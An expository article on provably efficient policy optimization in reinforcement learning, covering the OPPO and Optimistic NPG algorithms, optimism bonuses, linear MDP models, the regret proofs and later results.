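# Chi Jin's theory of provably efficient policy optimization in reinforcement learning

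## Policy optimization and the problem of exploration

Policy optimization is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Policy optimization improves the policy through many small changes, whereas value-based methods estimate how good each action is and choose the one with the highest estimate. The best-known policy optimization method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. Robotics, game playing and large language models all use policy optimization. For years, proofs that these methods find a good policy assumed that the agent already reached every part of its environment that matters.

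Chi Jin, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering according to his Princeton Engineering profile, co-wrote two papers that drop this assumption. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019; published at ICML in 2020) introduced the algorithm OPPO, and *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient* (Liu, Weisz and colleagues, 2023) introduced Optimistic NPG.

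### The setting

Both papers model the environment as an episodic Markov decision process (MDP). The agent acts for H steps per episode. At step h it observes a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward rₕ(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′|s,a). The agent does not know these transition probabilities, which do not depend on earlier states or actions. Every episode begins in the same state s₁. A policy π assigns a probability πₕ(a|s) to each action in each state at each step.

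The value function of a policy is the total reward to expect from a state onwards:

Vₕ^π(s) = E[ rₕ(sₕ,aₕ) + … + r_H(s_H,a_H) | sₕ = s, actions from π ].

The Q-function Qₕ^π(s,a) is the same expectation with the current action fixed at a and only the later actions left to π. Two identities, the Bellman equations, tie them together:

Vₕ^π(s) = Σₐ πₕ(a|s) Qₕ^π(s,a),

Qₕ^π(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′|s,a) Vₕ₊₁^π(s′).

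Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can therefore compute every value by starting at the last step and working backwards.

Theorists judge a learning algorithm by one of two measures. Regret is the total reward lost over K episodes relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight. With πₖ for the policy of episode k,

Regret(K) = max over π of Σₖ [ V₁^π(s₁) − V₁^πₖ(s₁) ].

If the rewards change between episodes, as OPPO allows, each term of the regret uses the rewards of its own episode. Sample complexity is the number of episodes needed to find a policy whose value at s₁ is within ε of the best policy's value. When the rewards stay fixed, a bound on regret yields a bound on sample complexity. If regret over K episodes is at most C√K, then a policy picked at random from the K that the agent used falls short of the best by at most C/√K on average, which is no more than ε once K reaches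 C²/ε².

### The exponential update

Suppose for now that the agent knows the Q-function of its old policy. A greedy method would put all the probability on the best action in each state. Policy optimization goes only part of the way: in state s, the new policy is the distribution p over actions that maximizes

Σₐ p(a) Q(s,a) − (1/α) · KL( p ‖ π_old(·|s) ).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ p(a) log[ p(a) / π_old(a|s) ], which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. α is the step size, and a small α penalizes departures from the old policy heavily. Cai and colleagues start from an objective for the whole episode, which is a linear approximation of the policy's value minus the KL penalty, both averaged over the states the old policy visits. Both parts are sums over states, so the problem splits into one small problem per state.

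The small problem has an exact solution. Define

π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) · exp(α Q(s,a)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives αQ(s,a) = log π_new(a|s) − log π_old(a|s) + log Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms with π_old cancel, which leaves

(1/α) · [ log Z − KL( p ‖ π_new(·|s) ) ].

Z does not depend on p, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p equals π_new. So the new policy is proportional to the old one times exp(step size × Q).

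If two actions are equally likely, with Q-values of 6 and 4, and the step size α is 0.5, their new weights are 0.5 × e³ ≈ 10.04 and 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69. Normalizing gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. A second update with the same Q-values would raise the better action's probability to about 0.88. Only the difference between the Q-values matters, so values of 106 and 104 would give the same probabilities. As α grows, the update approaches the greedy one.

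Researchers in several fields derived this formula separately. The natural policy gradient (NPG) is gradient ascent with the gradient rescaled by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) show that for a policy with one parameter per state and action, the rescaled step is exactly the exponential update, which is also the classical multiplicative weights rule of online learning. The penalized form of PPO also solves the same problem, but the more common version uses clipping instead.

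### The combination lock

The discussion so far assumed that the Q-values are known, but an agent has to estimate them from its own episodes. The combination lock is a standard example of how badly this estimation can fail.

Suppose the lock has 20 steps with two actions per step, and only one sequence of 20 actions earns a reward of 1, given at the end. Any wrong action moves the agent to a dead-end track, where it stays without reward until the episode ends. A uniform policy gets all 20 choices right with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in 1,048,576 episodes, so its chance of seeing the reward at least once in 100,000 episodes is about 9%. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same construction to prove a lower bound on learning from scratch.

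Until then, every episode returns 0, so every estimated Q-value is 0, and the exponential update multiplies every probability by exp(0) = 1, leaving the policy unchanged. The failure is not specific to this update rule. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) list plain policy gradient, NPG and Q-learning with occasional random actions as needing exponentially many samples when the agent always starts from one state.

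The lock is nonetheless a tiny environment. Counting the dead-end track, it has 39 combinations of step and state, each with two actions, so there are 78 actions to test. Undirected exploration fails on it, but an agent that recorded which actions it had tried and always headed for an untried one would test at least one new action per episode, and so would open the lock within 78 episodes.

The difficulty disappears when the values are exact. Agarwal and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper that NPG with exact gradients comes within ε of the best policy in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations, whatever the number of states and actions. They study endless episodes with a discount factor γ, where 1/(1−γ) plays the role of H. In the lock, the true Q-values at the last state on the right path are 1 and 0 from the start, so the update immediately shifts probability to the correct action there, then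 at the state before it, and so on back to the beginning, even though the agent almost never reaches that last state. The obstacle is getting values for states the current policy does not reach.

Ordinary gradient ascent does worse, because it can fail even with exact values. For a similar chain with four actions, the same 2019 paper shows that the exact gradient can be exponentially small in the length of the chain while the policy is still far from optimal. A tiny gradient may mean that the policy is nearly optimal or that it never visits the states that matter.

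### What the earlier proofs assumed

Earlier convergence proofs avoided the problem by assumption, in one of two ways.

Some gave the agent a simulator, or generative model, which takes any state and action and returns a reward and a next state. With a simulator the lock is trivial, since the agent can query step 20 directly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that, for a finite table of states and actions, querying all pairs equally often is already the most efficient approach known.

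Other proofs assumed coverage, meaning that the data include every state a good policy would visit, in reasonable proportion. In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues measured coverage with a distribution mismatch coefficient, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often training episodes start there. Their bound for projected gradient ascent grows with the square of this coefficient. If the lock's episodes began at a random one of its 39 combinations of step and state, a uniform policy would find the reward about once in 39 episodes. With one fixed starting state, the coefficient is infinite. Agarwal and colleagues write that a well-chosen starting distribution "circumvents the issues of strategic exploration".

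How serious this defect is depends on the environment. A programmer can often reset a game to any position, but nobody can restart a robot or a conversation with a customer from an arbitrary state. In some environments, plain methods also explore well enough by accident. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, note that MuZero did very well at Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without any special exploration technique. In their own experiments, however, replacing directed exploration with occasional random actions made learning clearly worse. They conclude that only some environments require directed exploration. A guarantee has to cover those environments too. Liu and colleagues use the term "exploration setting" for problems with no simulator and no coverage assumption, where the agent can influence which states it sees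 only by acting.

### Optimism

The usual remedy is optimism, where the algorithm adds a bonus to value estimates where data are scarce so that, with high probability, they exceed the true values. A simple bonus for an action tried n times is 2/√(n+1), which shrinks at roughly the same rate as the error of an average of n observations.

Suppose one action has an estimated value of 5.0 after 99 trials. Its bonus is 2/√100 = 0.2, so its score is 5.2. Another action has an estimated value of 4.5 after 3 trials. Its bonus is 2/√4 = 1, so its score is 5.5, and the agent tries it. If the estimate stays at 4.5, five more trials lower the score to about 5.17, and the agent goes back to the first action. Within a few trials, either the neglected action turns out to be good or its bonus becomes too small for the agent to keep choosing it.

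In an MDP the bonus has to reach back through time. The textbook treatment in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) computes estimates from the last step backwards and adds the bonus at every step:

Q̄ₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + Σₛ′ P̂ₕ(s′|s,a) V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) + bonusₕ(s,a),

with a cap at the largest possible value. P̂ stands for the observed transition frequencies, and V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) is the largest Q̄-value available in s′. The proof of optimism is a short induction. If the estimates for step h+1 are at least the true optimal values, and the bonus is at least as large as the error that P̂ introduces, then the estimates for step h are also at least the true optimal values. With rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1, a bonus of 2√(log(2SAHK/δ)/n) achieves this everywhere at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where S and A are the numbers of states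 and actions.

In the lock, an untried action at step 12 carries a large bonus, which raises the estimated value of the step-11 action that leads there, and so on back to step 1. This makes the agent more likely to repeat the 11 actions already found to be safe and then try a new one at step 12.

Optimism also limits the reward lost while learning. The loss in an episode is at most the sum of the bonuses and a similar error term along the path the agent took. After n visits to a state-action pair, its bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is less than 2√N. Total regret over K episodes therefore grows at most on the order of √K, so the average loss per episode goes to zero.

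### Two linear models

Counting visits works only when the agent returns to the same states. In large environments it may never see a state twice, and if nothing is assumed about how states are related, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows with √S, where S is the number of states. Theorists therefore assume structure that lets experience in one state inform estimates in another. Two linear assumptions matter here, and their names are easy to confuse.

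In a linear MDP, each state and action has a known list of d features, φ(s,a), and the environment satisfies

Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a) · μₕ(s′) and rₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a) · θₕ,

with μₕ and θₕ unknown. Substituting these into the Bellman equation shows that the Q-function of every policy is itself linear in φ, so learning it means fitting d numbers per step. A finite table is the special case with one feature for each pair of state and action, which gives d = SA.

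In a linear mixture MDP the known features involve the next state as well:

Pₕ(s′|s,a) = ψ(s,a,s′) · θₕ.

Ayoub and colleagues interpret the linear mixture MDP as a weighted sum of d known base models with unknown weights. Their examples include a queueing network with unknown arrival and processing rates. A tabular MDP with S states and A actions needs one feature for every triple of state, action and next state, so d = S²A. With 10 states and 4 actions, it has dimension 40 as a linear MDP and 400 as a linear mixture MDP, so bounds in terms of d are not directly comparable across the two models.

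Neither class of MDPs contains the other. A linear mixture MDP has only d unknown numbers in its transitions at each step, few enough to learn the whole model. A linear MDP has about S·d, because μₕ is a separate unknown vector for every next state, which is why Liu and colleagues consider it harder. OPPO's guarantee is for linear mixture MDPs, although Cai and colleagues call them "linear MDPs". Optimistic NPG handles linear MDPs as defined above.

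Optimism had already worked in linear MDPs, for a value-based method. LSVI-UCB, from the 2019 paper by Jin and colleagues, fits the Q-function by regularized least squares on all past data, from the last step to the first, and adds the bonus

β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), where Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over past visits.

The quantity under the root is one over the effective number of observations in the direction φ. For a finite table, Λ is diagonal with entries n+1, and the formula reduces to the earlier count-based bonus, β/√(n+1). Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is √(d³H⁴K), so finding an ε-optimal policy takes about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. The method needs no simulator, and neither quantity depends on the number of states.

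LSVI-UCB, however, acts greedily by taking the action with the highest optimistic score in every episode, so a small change in the estimates can make it switch to a different action in some state. OPPO uses the same kind of bonus in the exponential update.

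## The 2020 algorithm: optimistic PPO (OPPO)

Cai and colleagues prove a regret bound for OPPO that, unlike the guarantee for LSVI-UCB, holds even when rewards change between episodes.

### Rewards that change every episode

An adversary chooses each episode's reward functions just before the episode starts, and can base them on everything the agent has done so far. The transition probabilities stay the same throughout. Once the agent has acted, it sees the complete reward function, including the rewards for actions it didn't take and states it didn't visit. Theorists call this full-information feedback. The agent therefore only has to estimate the transitions, but it learns each episode's rewards too late to use them in that episode.

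Under these conditions, committing to whatever worked last time is risky. Suppose each episode has one step and two actions, and the actions take turns giving a reward of 1, with the other giving 0. Always choosing the same action gives an average reward of 0.5 per episode. A learner that chooses the action that was rewarded in the previous episode gets 0 from the second episode on.

With the exponential update and a step size of 0.1, the agent starts with equal probabilities and earns 0.5 in expectation. The update then raises the first action's probability to e^0.1/(e^0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.525, but the second action is rewarded next, so the agent earns 0.475. The next update restores equal probabilities and the cycle repeats, so the agent averages about 0.49 per episode. Over 1,000 episodes it falls about 12.5 short of the 500 that a fixed action earns, while the greedy learner falls short by nearly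 the full 500. The step size that Cai and colleagues prescribe for 1,000 episodes is about 0.037, which cuts the shortfall to less than 5.

When the rewards stay fixed and the Q-values are known exactly, a fully greedy method finds the best policy within H episodes, faster than any method that takes small steps. But an agent that has to estimate its Q-values from data cannot avoid regret of order √T in the worst case, where T = HK is the total number of steps. OPPO's regret grows no faster than √T, so taking small steps does not worsen the growth rate.

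### One episode of the algorithm

Let a superscript k mark quantities that belong to episode k. The agent begins the episode by updating its policy:

πₕᵏ(a|s) ∝ πₕᵏ⁻¹(a|s) · exp( α Q̄ₕᵏ⁻¹(s,a) ),

where Q̄ᵏ⁻¹ is the optimistic estimate from the end of the previous episode. The very first policy is uniform. The agent then acts for H steps and sees the reward functions rₕᵏ.

Next it evaluates the policy it has just used, working backwards from step H. At step h it already has an estimate V̄ₕ₊₁ᵏ of the value of each next state, and it needs the expectation of that estimate under the unknown transition probabilities. In a linear mixture MDP, where Pₕ(s′|s,a) = ψ(s,a,s′) · θₕ, this expectation is linear in θₕ:

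Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′|s,a) V̄ₕ₊₁ᵏ(s′) = φₕᵏ(s,a) · θₕ, with φₕᵏ(s,a) = Σₛ′ ψ(s,a,s′) V̄ₕ₊₁ᵏ(s′).

The agent can compute φₕᵏ, since it knows ψ and has V̄ₕ₊₁ᵏ. Only the d numbers in θₕ are missing. Each earlier episode j supplies one noisy measurement of them, because the estimated value of the state that the agent actually reached, V̄ₕ₊₁ʲ(sₕ₊₁ʲ), equals φₕʲ(sₕʲ,aₕʲ) · θₕ on average. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, combines the measurements by choosing the vector w that minimizes

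Σ_{j<k} [ V̄ₕ₊₁ʲ(sₕ₊₁ʲ) − φₕʲ(sₕʲ,aₕʲ) · w ]² + ‖w‖².

The new estimate adds the known reward and the bonus:

Q̄ₕᵏ = rₕᵏ + φₕᵏ · w + β √( (φₕᵏ)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φₕᵏ ), where Λ = I + Σ_{j<k} φₕʲ(φₕʲ)ᵀ.

The agent truncates the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that can remain, and averages it over its action probabilities to get V̄ₕᵏ. LSVI-UCB would instead take the maximum over actions. The factor β is of order H√d, up to logarithms.

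Zhong and Zhang (2023) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* that the sum over next states in φₕᵏ may require a great deal of computation, or even be intractable, when the state space is large.

### The regret bound and its proof

With step size α = √(2 log A/(H²K)), where A is the number of actions, the main theorem bounds the regret by a constant times

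√(d²H³T) · log(dT/ζ)

with probability at least 1 − ζ. Since T = HK, the square root equals dH²√K. The number of states does not appear. The number of actions enters only through its logarithm, which the theorem assumes to be at most of order d², up to logarithmic factors. Cai and colleagues write that both numbers may be infinite, but under this condition that can be true only of the states.

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, an exact formula for the gap between two policies π′ and π:

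V₁^π′(s₁) − V₁^π(s₁) = E_π′[ Σₕ Σₐ Qₕ^π(sₕ,a) · ( π′ₕ(a|sₕ) − πₕ(a|sₕ) ) ].

If an agent follows π′ for the first few steps and π afterwards, extending the π′ part by one step changes its expected reward by exactly one term of the sum over h. The equation holds because extending the π′ part from zero steps to all H adds up these terms. The states on the right are those that π′ visits, but the Q-function is that of π.

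In the regret, π′ is the best fixed policy π* and π is the agent's policy πᵏ. The algorithm has only the estimate Q̄ᵏ in place of the true Q-function, so the formula picks up correction terms. Write the prediction error as

ιₕᵏ(s,a) = rₕᵏ(s,a) + Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′|s,a) V̄ₕ₊₁ᵏ(s′) − Q̄ₕᵏ(s,a),

which is negative when Q̄ is too high. The regret is then exactly

Σₖ Σₕ E_π*[ Σₐ Q̄ₕᵏ(sₕ,a) · ( π*ₕ(a|sₕ) − πₕᵏ(a|sₕ) ) ] + M + Σₖ Σₕ ( E_π*[ ιₕᵏ(sₕ,aₕ) ] − ιₕᵏ(sₕᵏ,aₕᵏ) ).

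M is a sum of random fluctuations. The identity holds for any estimates, linear or not.

The first sum measures how far the policy lags behind its own Q-estimates. Take one state, and let p be the old action distribution, p′ the updated one and p* that of the best policy. Because log(p′/p) equals αQ̄ minus a constant, a short calculation gives

α Σₐ Q̄(a)( p*(a) − p′(a) ) = KL(p*‖p) − KL(p*‖p′) − KL(p′‖p).

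The regret involves p instead of p′, since the agent acted before it could update. Switching from one to the other costs at most αH·x, where x is the total absolute difference between p and p′. Pinsker's inequality makes KL(p′‖p) at least x²/2, and αHx − x²/2 is never more than α²H²/2. Dividing by α yields the mirror-descent bound:

Σₐ Q̄(a)( p*(a) − p(a) ) ≤ αH²/2 + (1/α)[ KL(p*‖p) − KL(p*‖p′) ].

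Summed over episodes, the divergences cancel in pairs because each episode's updated policy is the next episode's old policy. Only the first divergence remains, and it is at most log A because the initial policy is uniform. The cancellation requires each state to have the same weight in every episode, which holds because the expectation is always over the states that π* visits. Over H steps and K episodes, the total is at most αH³K/2 + H log A/α. The prescribed step size balances these two terms, giving a bound of √(2H³T log A). The argument does not require the Q̄ᵏ of successive episodes to be similar, so the adversary may change the rewards arbitrarily.

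The fluctuation M arises because the agent samples one action and one next state, while the formulas use averages over them. M is a martingale, meaning that each new term has mean zero given everything before it. It has 2T terms, none larger than 2H, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds their sum by √(16H²T log(4/ζ)) with high probability. This bound is smaller than the final one and does not depend on d.

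The prediction errors are where the earlier proofs needed coverage. E_π*[ι] is the error in states that the best policy visits, and the agent may have no data there. The bonus solves this problem. Cai and colleagues show that with high probability

−2 × bonus ≤ ιₕᵏ(s,a) ≤ 0

for all states and actions at once. The error under π* is then at most zero, however poorly the agent knows those states. What is left is the error along the agent's own path, at most twice the bonuses it encountered there.

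The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of these bonuses. Let u = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ be the squared uncertainty of a new observation. Adding the observation to Λ multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + u, so an observation with high uncertainty increases the determinant a lot. But the determinant starts at 1 and cannot exceed (1 + dH²K)^d after K episodes. Since min(1,u) ≤ 2 log(1+u), the squared uncertainties at each step, capped at 1, add up to at most 2d log(1 + dH²K). For d = H = 10 and K = 10,000, this is about 322, an average of 0.03 per episode. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their square roots add up to at most √(K · 2d log(1 + dH²K)). Multiplying by β, which is about H√d, and by the H steps gives dH²√K, the dominant part of the regret.

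### What the bound amounts to in numbers

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average loss per episode is dH²/√K. No policy can lose more than H per episode, so the bound is informative only when K exceeds d²H². With d = H = 10, that requires more than 10,000 episodes, and the bound falls to 1, a tenth of the maximum loss, after a million episodes.

The threshold is much higher for finite tables, because there d = S²A. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, d is 400 and the threshold is 16 million episodes. Cai and colleagues list an older tabular method whose regret grows with S√A instead of S²A.

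The combination lock is a harder test. It has two states per step and two actions, so d = 8, and an agent can lose at most 1 per episode. With 20 steps, the bound falls below 1 after about 10 million episodes, while a uniform policy opens the lock about once in a million episodes. With 40 steps, the bound falls below 1 after about 164 million episodes, while a uniform policy opens the lock about once in 1.1 trillion. The theorem replaces exponential growth in H with growth like H⁴, which helps greatly on long problems but not on short ones.

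### The error in the first version

In the first version of the paper, Cai and colleagues instead claimed regret of order √(d³H³T) for linear MDPs, in which Pₕ(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a) · μₕ(s′). Lingxiao Wang, Wen Sun and Sham Kakade found a flaw in the proof, and Cai and colleagues credit them in the acknowledgements of the corrected version. The corrected bound appears in the paper's ICML publication record.

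The flaw was in the regression, where the first version fitted the current value estimate V̄ₕ₊₁ᵏ to the next states of all past episodes. Because V̄ₕ₊₁ᵏ is computed from those same episodes, the noise in the regression no longer has mean zero. In an extreme case, if a state leads to 1,000 equally likely next states and the agent has seen 10 different ones, a function chosen afterwards to equal 1 on those 10 states and 0 elsewhere averages 1 in the data, although its true expectation is 0.01.

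The standard remedy is to prove that the regression is accurate for every value function the algorithm could produce. The bonus then has to grow with the square root of the logarithm of the covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate all of these value functions closely. This growth is acceptable for LSVI-UCB. Its value function is the maximum of a Q-estimate, and a vector with d entries and a d × d matrix determine the whole estimate, so the logarithm is about d².

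In policy optimization, the value function also depends on the policy, and the exponential update builds the policy from all earlier Q-estimates:

πₕᵏ(a|s) ∝ exp( α[ Q̄ₕ¹(s,a) + … + Q̄ₕᵏ⁻¹(s,a) ] ).

Describing it takes about d² numbers for every past episode. Zhong and Zhang explain that the logarithm of the covering number can therefore grow in proportion to K. The bonus then needs an extra factor of √K, and the regret bound grows linearly in K, which makes it vacuous. The first version used a β of order dH, as if the covering number were the same as for LSVI-UCB.

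The correction changed both the model and the regression targets. In a linear mixture MDP, the unknown vector θₕ is the same for every value function, and only the known features φₕʲ change. The regression can therefore use the value function computed in each past episode. V̄ₕ₊₁ʲ depends only on the episodes before j and the rewards of episode j, all fixed before the agent reached sₕ₊₁ʲ, so the noise from that random next state has mean zero and a standard concentration inequality applies directly. Because the proof needs no covering argument over a class of functions, β falls from order dH to order √d·H.

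The same change of targets would not have fixed the original claim. In a linear MDP, the regression estimates the vector Σₛ′ μₕ(s′)V(s′), which depends on V, so targets computed with an old value function would give an estimate of the wrong vector.

The correction changed d³ to d² in the bound, but didn't improve it, because d counts different things in the two models. For a table with 10 states and 4 actions, the first version has d = 40 and a factor √d³ of about 253, while the corrected version has d = 400 and a factor √d² of 400. More importantly, the theorem no longer applied to linear MDPs, the model for which LSVI-UCB had its guarantee.

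### Later work with full information

He, Zhou and Gu (2022) kept OPPO's setting and improved the dependence on H. Their regret bound is of order dH^(3/2)√K instead of dH²√K, and they proved a matching lower bound. The improvement comes from weighted regression, which gives precise observations more influence than noisy ones. With d = H = 10, their regret bound becomes informative at 1,000 episodes instead of 10,000.

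Zhong and Zhang returned to linear MDPs in 2023 with OPPO+. To avoid the covering problem, OPPO+ divides the K episodes into batches and changes the policy only at the start of each batch, so the policy depends on one Q-estimate per batch. With L batches, the regret from the bonuses scales as √(LK), and the regret from updating less often scales as K/√L. Both are of order K^(3/4) when L is about √K. The full regret bound is d^(3/4)H²K^(3/4).

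OPPO+ updates its policy in batches and evaluates policies on the average reward function of the previous batch. If it used only the rewards from the episodes in which it updates, the adversary could set those rewards to zero and choose the rest freely.

At this slower rate, the bound becomes informative only after about 10 million episodes when d = H = 10. Sherman and colleagues later achieved a √K rate for linear MDPs with full information.

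### When the agent sees only the rewards it receives

All of these bounds assume that the agent sees the whole reward function after each episode. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the rewards along its own path, as a robot or a recommendation system usually would, so it must estimate both the rewards and the transitions.

With bandit feedback, the regret bound must depend on the number of states, unlike OPPO's. The linear mixture model puts no structure on the rewards, so the agent has to learn the reward of each state-action pair separately. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower bound for this case that contains the term √(HSAK), where S now counts the states of all steps together. Research on bandit feedback has therefore focused on tabular MDPs and on linear MDPs whose rewards are also linear.

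In the tabular setting, Shani and colleagues (2020) gave the first policy optimization algorithm with sublinear regret under adversarial rewards, bandit feedback and unknown transitions. Its regret grows like K^(2/3). Luo and colleagues (2021) lowered the regret to H²S√(AK) with dilated bonuses. A dilated bonus is the current uncertainty plus the bonuses expected at later steps, with the later bonuses multiplied by 1 + 1/H. This multiplier compounds to less than e ≈ 2.72 over the episode, and the increase offsets the extra regret that the bonuses themselves cause in the exponential update.

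In *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026) obtained regret bounds for tabular MDPs that shrink when the adversary is mild, for example when the rewards change slowly. The bounds still include a term for learning the transitions, which they prove no algorithm can avoid. With full information, their worst-case regret is HS√(AK), which shows that policy optimization does not need the extra factor of H in the result by Luo and colleagues.

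Progress in linear MDPs with bandit feedback was slower. Luo and colleagues also proved the first bound without a simulator, which was of order K^(14/15). At that rate, halving the average loss takes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times as many episodes. After several improvements, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2023) reached K^(3/4) with an efficient algorithm in *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback*, reducing this factor to 16. They also reached √K, which reduces it to 4, but only with a method that treats exponentially many policies as separate options.

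The difficulty is estimating a reward function from scattered observations. If the agent visits a state and action with probability 0.1 and receives 0.5 there, it can record 0.5/0.1 = 5 on each visit and 0 otherwise, which is right on average. But it has to know the probability 0.1, which depends on the unknown transitions and on a policy that keeps changing. Past episodes come from different policies, and using them had added a factor of √S to the bound in the tabular setting. Freezing the policy to collect new data had led to the K^(3/4) bound in linear MDPs.

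Kulkarni and colleagues removed both drawbacks by evaluating each policy on later episodes while the agent keeps updating. They accept each later episode with a probability based on how likely the old policy was to choose the same actions, so that the accepted episodes look as if the old policy had produced them. This works only because the updates are small enough to keep neighbouring policies similar. For state-action pairs that the agent visits too rarely, they skip the estimate and rely on a large bonus. In tabular MDPs, the regret is of order H^(5/2)√(SAK), which matches the lower bound in S, A and K. In linear MDPs, it is of order d³H⁴√K, the first √K bound in that setting for an efficient policy optimization method with bandit feedback. Their adversary is weaker than OPPO's in one respect, since it must fix all the rewards in advance and cannot react to the agent.

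## The 2023 algorithm: Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient

Unlike OPPO, Optimistic NPG has a guarantee for linear MDPs, because it evaluates each policy on recent data instead of all past episodes. In this setting, the rewards are fixed rather than chosen by an adversary, but the agent has to learn the reward function from the rewards it receives. Liu and colleagues bound the sample complexity, not the regret.

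### Earlier methods for linear MDPs

Two policy optimization methods already worked in linear MDPs without a simulator or a coverage assumption. One of them, PC-PG (Agarwal et al., 2020), maintains a policy cover, which is a mixture of all the policies learned so far. In each round it runs a policy optimizer from states the cover reaches, with a reward bonus for state-action pairs the cover rarely reaches, and adds the resulting policy to the cover. This builds the broad starting distribution that earlier proofs had assumed. PC-PG's sample complexity is poly(d)/ε¹¹, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 2,048.

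*Cautiously Optimistic Policy Optimization and Exploration with Linear Function Approximation* (Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal, 2021) reduced this factor to 8. Its algorithm, COPOE, needs about d³/((1−γ)¹³ε³) samples. Most of the improvement comes from running the optimizer less often. PC-PG runs it in every round, but COPOE runs it only when the data have changed substantially, which happens about d log N times in N rounds. COPOE also reuses episodes from slightly older policies, weighting each one by how much more or less likely the current policy is to choose the same actions. The bound, which counts single steps instead of episodes, still comes to 10¹⁶ steps for d = 10, 1/(1−γ) = 10 and ε = 1.

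Unlike Optimistic NPG, PC-PG and COPOE estimate values from the total rewards of complete runs, without using the Bellman equation. This is an advantage when the environment is only approximately linear, because their guarantees depend on the average error over the states that a good policy visits, whereas LSVI-UCB's guarantee requires the error to be small everywhere. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PC-PG and COPOE may have stronger guarantees when the linear model is wrong, and they analyse only the case where it is exactly right.

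### The loop

Optimistic NPG starts from the uniform policy and performs U updates. Each update has up to three steps:

1. If the current batch of data has already served m updates, the agent discards it and runs the current policy for N new episodes.
2. The agent computes an optimistic estimate Q̄ of the current policy's Q-function from the batch.
3. It applies the exponential update in every state, using Q̄ and a step size α.

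At the end, the algorithm returns one of the U policies at random.

For linear MDPs, step 2 first splits the batch into H groups of N/H episodes, one for each step of the episode. Working backwards from step H, the agent uses group h to fit rₕ + V̄ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) as a linear function of φ(sₕ,aₕ) by ridge regression. It adds the usual bonus β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with Λ computed from group h alone, and truncates the result to between 0 and H to get Q̄ₕ. As in OPPO, V̄ₕ is the average of Q̄ₕ over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

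Discarding data can make the agent return to regions it has already explored. If the latest batch contains no visits to a region, the bonus there is large again, even if the agent explored it thoroughly in earlier batches, and the updates push the policy back towards it. The guarantee allows for these repeated visits because it concerns the average quality of all U policies, which is also why the algorithm returns one of them at random.

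### The two conditions and the theorem

The main theorem treats the evaluation step as a black box that has to satisfy two conditions with high probability. The first is optimism. For every state, action and step,

Q̄ₕ(s,a) ≥ rₕ(s,a) + Σₛ′ Pₕ(s′|s,a) V̄ₕ₊₁(s′).

The other condition is consistency, which limits how far the estimate can exceed the true value of the current policy π at the initial state:

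V̄₁(s₁) − V₁^π(s₁) ≤ √(L/N), up to logarithms.

L measures how hard the environment is to learn. The agent can satisfy consistency with data from the current policy alone, because consistency does not require accurate estimates in states that the policy rarely visits.

Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that the returned policy is within a constant times ε of the best one with probability at least 1/2, for the following parameters (up to constants and logarithms):

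- U = H⁴ log A/ε² updates
- N = L/ε² episodes per batch
- step size α = ε/H³
- at most m = H/ε updates per batch

To raise the probability to 1 − δ, one can run the algorithm about log(1/δ) times, test each returned policy and keep the best.

The proof splits the loss of each policy into two parts, V₁* − V̄₁ and V̄₁ − V₁^π, where V₁* is the best policy's value at s₁. The performance difference lemma and optimism bound the first part by how far the policy lags behind its own Q-estimates. This lag averages at most about H log A/(αU) + αH³ over the U updates, by the mirror-descent bound from the analysis of OPPO. Both terms equal ε when α = ε/H³ and U = H⁴ log A/ε². Consistency bounds the second part by √(L/N), which is ε when N = L/ε².

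The total number of episodes is the number of batches, U/m, times N. A purely on-policy agent collects a new batch for every update, so m = 1 and the total is LH⁴ log A/ε⁴. Liu and colleagues describe this bound as the first polynomial guarantee for a purely on-policy method in the exploration setting. Reusing each batch for m = H/ε updates reduces the total to LH³ log A/ε³.

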